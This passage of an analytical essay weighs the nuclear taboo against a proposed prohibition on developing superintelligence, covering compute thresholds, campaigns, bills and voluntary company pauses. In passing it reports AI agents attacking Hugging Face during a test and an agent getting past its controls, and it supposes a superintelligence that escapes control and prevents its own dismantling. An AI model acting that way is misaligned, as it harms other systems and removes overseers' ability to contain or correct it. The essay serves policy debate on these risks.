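The rule that a human must decide whether to use nuclear weapons is simple enough to serve as one of Schelling's focal points. But a record of following it can't become more valuable with age, as the record of nuclear non-use did, because no one can tell how many years have passed without a machine making that decision.

It is also doubtful that leaders keep this rule because they expect others to. An American president who learned that Russia had automated its launch decisions would usually still want to make his own. For now, this makes the norm sturdier than a convention, since a rival's breach would not remove his reason for following it. If warning times shrink until waiting for a person looks dangerous, each side's restraint may come to depend on the other's, and the lack of any way to check whether the other has automated will then matter a great deal.

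Some of the evidence fits Tannenwald's account better. No major nuclear power publicly defends machine launch, and even Ford, who sees some logic in it, confines it to a war that is already destroying the world. Keeping a person in charge has become part of how governments describe a responsible nuclear power, much as rejecting nuclear use became part of being a civilised state. Decades of films about computers that start nuclear wars have probably strengthened this norm, as images of Hiroshima strengthened the nuclear taboo.

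But this norm forbids handing over a decision, whereas the nuclear taboo forbids using a weapon. A president who personally orders a city destroyed on a machine's recommendation has kept the promise. People also don't reliably choose restraint, as the surveys of attitudes to nuclear strikes showed. The psychologist Paul Slovic argues that compassion fails to grow with the number of victims, so a leader may feel little difference between a hundred thousand deaths and a million. Governments could also use the promise to make their arsenals look safer than they are, which would be a permissive effect of the kind Tannenwald describes.

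Human decisions still matter to the nuclear taboo because it can restrain only people who feel it or have to face others who do. Much of Tannenwald's best evidence concerns officials who objected before a decision reached the president. When Cheney asked about nuclear options in 1991, Powell objected to using them. A planning program asked the same question would probably have listed targets. A promise of human control that covers only the final order would let governments replace everyone in Powell's position with AI, leaving the president as the only person who could refuse.

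## Could a prohibition form around developing superintelligence?

The nuclear taboo forbids using nuclear weapons, and governments have kept to it while building up their arsenals. In 1986, after forty-one years of non-use, they owned about 70,000 warheads. A prohibition on developing superintelligence would require governments to give up the capability itself, and the record of non-use is little evidence that they would.

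### Why forbid the making?

A nuclear warhead does nothing until someone launches it, so a government can own one without using it. Campaigners believe that owning a superintelligence could not be separated from using it. Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, argues in an essay for the online magazine Persuasion that superintelligent systems would be agents with their own objectives, and that nobody could control them as they control a weapon. If he is right, building one would be the dangerous step, whatever a company planned to do with it afterward. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face while they were only taking a test.

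Some diplomats take a similar view of nuclear weapons. Xolisa Mabhongo of South Africa, who presided over the first review conference of the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons in late 2026, said that the idea of keeping the weapons "in perpetuity" and never using them "defies credibility", according to a UN News report. The treaty bans developing, making and owning them as well as using them, which makes it a closer parallel to a ban on superintelligence than the taboo is. Protesters outside OpenAI's headquarters in November 2026 wanted an agreement like the Non-Proliferation Treaty, according to HeadTopics' *Manifestations Stop The AI Race*. But that treaty let five states keep nuclear weapons, and the protesters were not asking for a similar exception for superintelligence.

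Supporters of the 2017 treaty knew the nuclear states would not join. They had seen the landmine treaty influence countries that never signed it, and they hoped a ban would make owning nuclear weapons shameful, so that banks, voters and allied governments would put pressure on the owners. They negotiated under the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto, and 122 states voted for the text. Africanews' *South Africa says global tensions 'no reason' to slow down nuclear disarmament* (2026) describes members' duties to help victims of nuclear explosions and clean up contaminated land. These duties keep attention on what the weapons do to people.

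The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons has had modest results. No nuclear-armed state or NATO member has joined. ABP, the largest Dutch pension fund, announced in 2018 that it would sell its shares in companies that make nuclear weapons. The treaty's members condemned all nuclear threats in June 2022, and the G20 took a similar position that November, though India and China had their own reasons to object to Russia's threats. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said at the review conference that nuclear states were still improving their arsenals and in some cases enlarging them. Nine years is not long for a stigma to develop, since the nuclear taboo took longer, but many people who want a ban on superintelligence think companies could build it within ten years.

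The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 is a harder test, because the countries that made the weapons joined it. It bans developing, producing and stockpiling them, but it has no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly built the largest germ-weapons programme ever. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Western governments could not prove otherwise. A senior scientist defected in 1989 with details of the programme, and President Boris Yeltsin admitted to it in 1992. The stigma survived, in that no government now says it wants germ weapons, but it did not stop a great power from making them in secret for almost two decades. An AI laboratory would be harder to hide, because it needs far more equipment and electricity.

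### Looking for a line

A ban on developing something needs a line past which the work becomes illegal. Only a few companies could try to build a superintelligence today, so once people learned of a breach, they would probably know whom to blame. In other respects, though, crossing the proposed lines would be harder to recognise than using a nuclear weapon.

| Proposed line | Is it a difference in kind? | Could outsiders see a crossing? | Would people find a crossing horrible? |
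|---|---|---|---|
| **More than a set amount of computing in training** | No, because any number is much like the next | Partly, since data centres are visible but the work inside them is not | Very few would |
| **AI that builds its successor without people** | Yes, but companies approach it gradually | No, unless an insider or the developer reveals it | Perhaps, since it is easy to picture |
| **AI that outperforms humans at most or all mental tasks** | Only if people agree on the tasks | Not until someone tests the finished system | Many fear it, but some look forward to it |

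A limit on computing is the easiest of these to police. Miotti notes that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all of the most advanced AI chips, using machines from a single Dutch supplier. Inspectors would at least know where to find large data centres, which use as much power as small cities. Researchers have followed the construction of one in the United Arab Emirates with free satellite pictures.

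It is much harder to say what the limit should be. A bill in the United States Senate, S. 2938, defines an advanced AI system as one that took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train, according to CongressDocket. Biden chose the same number in 2023, and by outside estimates several companies have since passed it. Any limit also goes out of date as training methods improve. If better methods halved the computing needed for a given ability every year, then after about three years and four months a developer could do with 10^26 operations what once took 10^27, without crossing the line. Miotti himself expects that the necessary resources might become too small to monitor within a few years.

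Governments sometimes keep to arbitrary numerical limits. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. American officials spent years accusing Moscow of cheating, partly because they misjudged how Soviet rock carried the shock waves. The limit was useful, but nobody thought a test of 151 kilotons was abhorrent. A limit on computing could work the same way, as a technical rule that needs inspectors and regular revision.

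"No AI may build the next AI without people" is a better slogan, and it marks a real difference. But a company could cross that line without making a conspicuous decision to do so. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that its Claude models led under 1% of the company's AI research and development in February and 26% in August. Claude did this work under human supervision. The figures are rough because Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, and outsiders know them only because the company chose to publish them.

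Nobody can tell from these figures when people would drop out of the work. If the share kept rising by 25 points every six months, it would reach 100% in about a year and a half. If instead the odds that Claude leads a given piece of work kept growing about 35-fold every six months, as they did between February and August, the share would pass 90% by the following February. Or it could stall at 40% because the remaining work is harder. Even at 99%, the company could keep one scientist to approve Claude's plans and truthfully say that a person was in charge. A limit at 50% would be easier to enforce in principle, but it would be another arbitrary number, and it would depend on how the company counts.

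Defining superintelligence by what it can do seems more direct, but the campaigners have not settled on one definition. Hardin's (2026) press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, describes it as AI that can outperform all humans at "most cognitive tasks". The introduction to the Statement on Superintelligence, which the press release promotes, uses the phrase "essentially all cognitive tasks". On a list of 100 tasks, the first could mean 51 and the second 98. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of a bill they proposed in Congress, sets a lower bar. The bill would ban AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, and a lawyer could argue that current models already do this.

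People writing down a limit separately, as in Schelling's test, would be unlikely to agree on this one. The definitions also share a timing problem, because developers learn what a model can do by testing it after training, and a ban on development has to stop them before then. Inspectors would need an earlier sign that a project was heading towards superintelligence. The most obvious sign is the amount of computing, which again requires choosing a number. The bill partly addresses this by pausing all advanced AI development until a new federal agency has written rules. A temporary pause on all advanced development is a simpler limit than a permanent ban on superintelligence, although "advanced" also needs a definition.

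### The campaign for a ban

In September 2025 more than 200 prominent people, including ten Nobel laureates, signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines. They asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things that AI must never do. They suggested examples but left the choice to governments, so supporters could sign without agreeing on what to prohibit. But governments were far from an agreement as the deadline approached. At a summit in Barbados in November 2026, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, was still asking them to begin discussions on a framework, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*.

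The Statement on Superintelligence followed in October 2025. It called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that companies could build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supported building it. AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025) reported that more than 700 people had signed when the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit organisation, published it. By June 2026 the institute counted 134,015 signatures. The signatories included the AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Prince Harry, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, and Trump's former chief strategist Steve Bannon. Rice and Bannon agree on few political causes, so their shared support makes this one harder to dismiss as partisan.

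The Statement's conditions affect what kind of norm it could produce. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed it, said that it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. People who hold a taboo don't expect scientists to lift it, but the Statement would lose much of its force if most researchers became satisfied that superintelligence was safe. In that respect, it is closer to the position that the summit on genome editing took in 2023. Other signatories went further than Russell, including the evangelical leader Johnnie Moore, who called making such machines immoral as well as dangerous.

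Hardin also cites an American poll that the Future of Life Institute released with the Statement. In the poll, 64% said that companies should not develop superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and controllable, and only 5% supported the current lack of regulation. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, concluded that 95% of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence". The poll doesn't support this, because people who were undecided or who wanted light regulation also fall outside the 5%. The 64% is better evidence of support for a prohibition, but the surveys on nuclear weapons showed that support for a rule can fall quickly once respondents hear its disadvantages, and here the disadvantage might be losing to China.

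People inside the industry asked for a different kind of restraint in the July 2026 open letter "Pacing the Frontier" and in Amodei's September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the speed of development across the industry, and cooperating with other countries. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for its competitors, and Altman said OpenAI would match it. Amodei wants companies to build the same systems more slowly, whereas the Statement's signatories want them to build no superintelligence for now. A slower pace might give governments time to agree on a prohibition, or might persuade them that one was unnecessary.

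It is unusual for the people building a technology to be among those promoting a norm against it. McNamara (2024), in *Nuclear Arms Control Policies and Safety in Artificial Intelligence*, thinks that a stigma like the nuclear taboo could form around dangerous AI practices, but points out that the experts who would design the rules have closer ties to commercial interests than the nuclear scientists had, since those scientists worked on government programmes. Warnings from someone like Amodei, like Dulles's complaints, are credible because they seem to go against the speaker's interests. But a company near the front may benefit from rules that make it harder for others to catch up.

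Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced their bill on 3 September and cited the Hugging Face attack. It would forbid anyone to develop or deploy superintelligence, provide for the supervised destruction of any that existed, and commit the United States to seeking a worldwide ban. Companies that broke the law could lose their right to exist, and individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years, which Sanders and Casar compare to the existing penalties for illegally developing nuclear weapons. It was unclear how much support the bill would get, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). Such a criminal law could begin to create a stigma even if no other country followed.

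Events in the autumn mostly added endorsements of restraint. Dozens of speakers and a few governments wanted AI managed more carefully, and several leaders at the UN in September asked for the race to be slowed or better coordinated. In *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, Aguirre (2026) welcomed this on behalf of the Future of Life Institute but wanted practical measures. Emmanuel Macron said that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed his Paris Call for AI Security. In November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that it was hard to imagine people keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than they are, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Yassamin Ansari, a member of Congress, responded by calling for a ban. But only about a hundred people came to the protest at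 OpenAI's headquarters, and similar or smaller gatherings were planned in some twenty other cities. The marches against nuclear testing in the 1950s drew far larger crowds.

### The case for carrying on

Trump has rejected limits on AI. At the September summit with Xi, he said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). In November he opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" the technology, though VOA reports that he also said "we have to be careful". Xi's position sounds closer to the campaigners'. He told Trump that their countries should ensure AI always remains under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). But Chinese companies are still trying to catch up with American ones,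 and Xi could support human control without supporting a prohibition if he expects Chinese engineers to achieve it.

At the end of September, Trump also ordered federal agencies to call artificial intelligence "Super Intelligence". Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'* quotes the order, which defines the new term as whatever American law already calls artificial intelligence. That definition covers even spam filters, which makes a ban on superintelligence sound absurd. Lawler's *Trump and CEOs try to shed AI's toxic branding* (2026) describes the change as part of an effort to improve the technology's image. Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) cites a poll in which 79% of Americans thought AI safety was more important than having the most advanced models.

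Dulles tried something similar in the 1950s, when he wanted people to see atomic weapons as ordinary weapons, but he failed. Trump has an easier task, because few people had a clear idea of what superintelligence meant. The order doesn't change how Congress can define the word in a statute, so it has little legal effect on a ban, though it could have more effect on public argument. VOA, which is funded by the US government, already writes "SI" for ordinary AI.

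The usual argument against a ban is competition with China. In *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*, Kluth describes this competition as a prisoner's dilemma, where two players would both do better by cooperating, but each does better by cheating, whatever the other does. Each country would be safer if both slowed down, but each has to assume that the other might not. Kluth hopes the two governments can turn the contest into a stag hunt, where each player does best by cooperating as long as the other does too.

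An example with invented numbers shows the difference between the two games. Suppose a country that builds superintelligence alone gains 10 units and its rival loses 10, while neither gains an advantage if both build it. Suppose also that building it carries some chance of a catastrophe in which each country loses 100 units, and that a second builder doesn't raise this chance. If the chance is 5%, a country that builds alone expects 10 − 5 = 5 units, more than the 0 it would get if neither built. If its rival builds, it expects −5 by building too and −15 by not building. Each country does better by building whatever its rival does, so both build, and each expects −5.

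If the chance is 20%, building alone brings 10 − 20 = −10 units, worse than the 0 from both stopping, so a country that expects its rival to stop will stop too. But a country that expects its rival to build does better by building (−20) than by stopping (−30). Above a 10% chance of catastrophe, a convention against building can hold without any moral belief, as long as each side can see that the other has stopped. Below 10%, each side is better off breaking it. Miotti writes that no country has an interest in anyone developing superintelligence, including itself. That is true for governments that believe the danger is great, but Trump, who has said that "whoever wins AI wins", evidently does not believe this.

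Much therefore depends on whether the danger is real, and many experts doubt that it is. McNamara reports that some see little scientific evidence that AI threatens human existence and think the comparison with nuclear weapons distracts from more realistic failures, such as faults in AI that runs a power grid. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly, as electricity did, and argue that drastic measures against superintelligence could do harm by concentrating the technology in a few hands. Opponents also argue that a ban would deprive people of AI's benefits. Campaigners reply that companies could still build specialised tools to cure diseases, but nobody has settled whether a tool good enough to make major discoveries would also have the general abilities that a ban would forbid.

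A prohibition on superintelligence would have to rest on a prediction of what it would do, and the people best qualified to make that prediction disagree. Nuclear strategists disagreed about when to use the bomb, but they agreed on what it did to a city.

### Can a pause become a tradition?

Companies have already stopped some of their work voluntarily. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it had paused some training for its newest models for two weeks, and it held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its own account, *Path to Astra* (September 2026). Six days after restarting, it began releasing GPT-6 Astra, which it had just placed in its highest category of hacking risk. After another agent got past its controls on 20 September, OpenAI paused more work on its most capable models. It then shelved the release of the next version, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI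 shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026). Anthropic also suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks that summer.

These pauses cost real money and show that companies can stop when they want to. But OpenAI decided for itself what to stop, when to stop and when it was safe to restart, and outsiders had to take its word for all of this. Pauses are also meant to end. Johnson could point to nineteen years without nuclear use, but a company that restarts after two weeks builds no such record, and nobody would accuse it of breaking a promise.

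Anthropic's safety policy once committed it to pausing development if it lacked adequate safeguards, before anything had gone wrong and for as long as necessary. In February 2026 it removed this commitment and said that it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026). Critics could reasonably see this as proof that companies abandon voluntary promises when keeping them would mean falling behind. A party to one of Schelling's conventions would also behave this way, since it makes little sense to keep to a limit that rivals ignore. In September Anthropic asked for the kind of coordination that would let a company keep such a promise without falling behind. This sequence suggests that a company will pause briefly for its own safety but won't accept an open-ended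 pause alone. Zack Davis, a former software engineer who spoke at the San Francisco protest, said much the same about both companies and countries.

Nuclear testing is a useful comparison because tests are part of developing weapons and governments have twice suspended them voluntarily. The suspension of 1958 lasted less than three years. Eisenhower announced at the end of 1959 that the United States no longer considered itself bound, France tested its first bomb in 1960, and the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961 and soon exploded the largest bomb ever made. The suspensions of the early 1990s have lasted, with no Russian test since the last Soviet one in 1990 and no American test since 1992, even though the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty has never come into force. By then the superpowers had tested more than enough and could study their weapons with computers, so they gave up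 less by stopping.

Seismometers were also good enough by the 1990s to detect almost any test, so each government could rely on the others' testing record. The outside evaluators whom Amodei and Altman have promised to admit could similarly confirm that an AI training run had stopped, but only if they were free to publish what they found. If several companies paused together, for a stated reason and with witnesses, people could at least remember the pause and judge later behaviour against it.

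### A breach that nobody can repair

Norms against weapons have usually survived violations. Governments responded to gas attacks by renewing the ban on gas, and Doyle thinks that diplomatic and conventional measures might restore the nuclear taboo after a nuclear attack. If the worst fears about superintelligence are right, people would lose control after the first breach and could not restore the prohibition, so it would have to work every time.

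This is a much higher standard than the nuclear taboo has had to meet. If the chance of someone building a forbidden superintelligence were 1% a year, the chance of the ban lasting fifty years would be about 61% (0.99^50). To raise that to 95%, governments would have to cut the yearly risk to about 0.1%, even as the necessary computers got cheaper and more people learned how to use them. South Africa built six atomic bombs and later dismantled them, but a superintelligence that had escaped control would presumably prevent anyone from dismantling it.

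A breach that went well could end the norm just as permanently as one that went badly. Suppose a company secretly built a superintelligence that obeyed its owners and designed a cure for cancer. Schelling feared that a nuclear weapon might one day prove useful, and this would be the same problem on a larger scale. Every government would want a superintelligence, and the people who had warned against it would look foolish, although one success would be weak evidence that the next attempt was safe. Whether a violation went well or badly, people could therefore hardly learn from it to strengthen the norm.

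Supporters reply that fear alone has led governments to act before a disaster. *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026) urges them to act now "instead of waiting for another warning shot". Bans on blinding lasers and human cloning came before anyone had used either technology on people, but few people wanted to. The ozone layer is a slightly better example. In 1974 two chemists calculated that gases from spray cans would destroy it, and in 1978 the United States banned most cans that used those gases, years before anyone found the hole over Antarctica. But American companies could use other propellants, and other scientists could test the predicted reaction in a laboratory.

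The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 is the strongest example of rivals giving up a capability they valued because of a danger that existed only in theory. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to build nationwide defences against each other's missiles, although both had been developing them and many officials wanted them. Neither side had suffered a disaster, but they feared that each would answer the other's defences with more missiles, and that a country that felt protected might be readier to attack. It also helped that many experts doubted the defences would work, and that satellites could spot the huge radars they needed. The treaty lasted until 2002, when the United States withdrew because it wanted defences against smaller countries.

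Large data centres are about as easy to see as those radars were, so this history best supports a ban in the form of a limit on very large training runs. The limit would have the weaknesses of any numerical threshold, and it would not last for ever. It might not need to, because the Statement's signatories want a ban only until scientists agree that superintelligence would be safe. With a 1% yearly risk of a breach, the chance of getting through ten years without one is about 90%. Bengio thinks that researchers first have to learn how to design systems incapable of harming people. Miotti sees no technical solution in sight, and if he is right, ten years would not be nearly enough.
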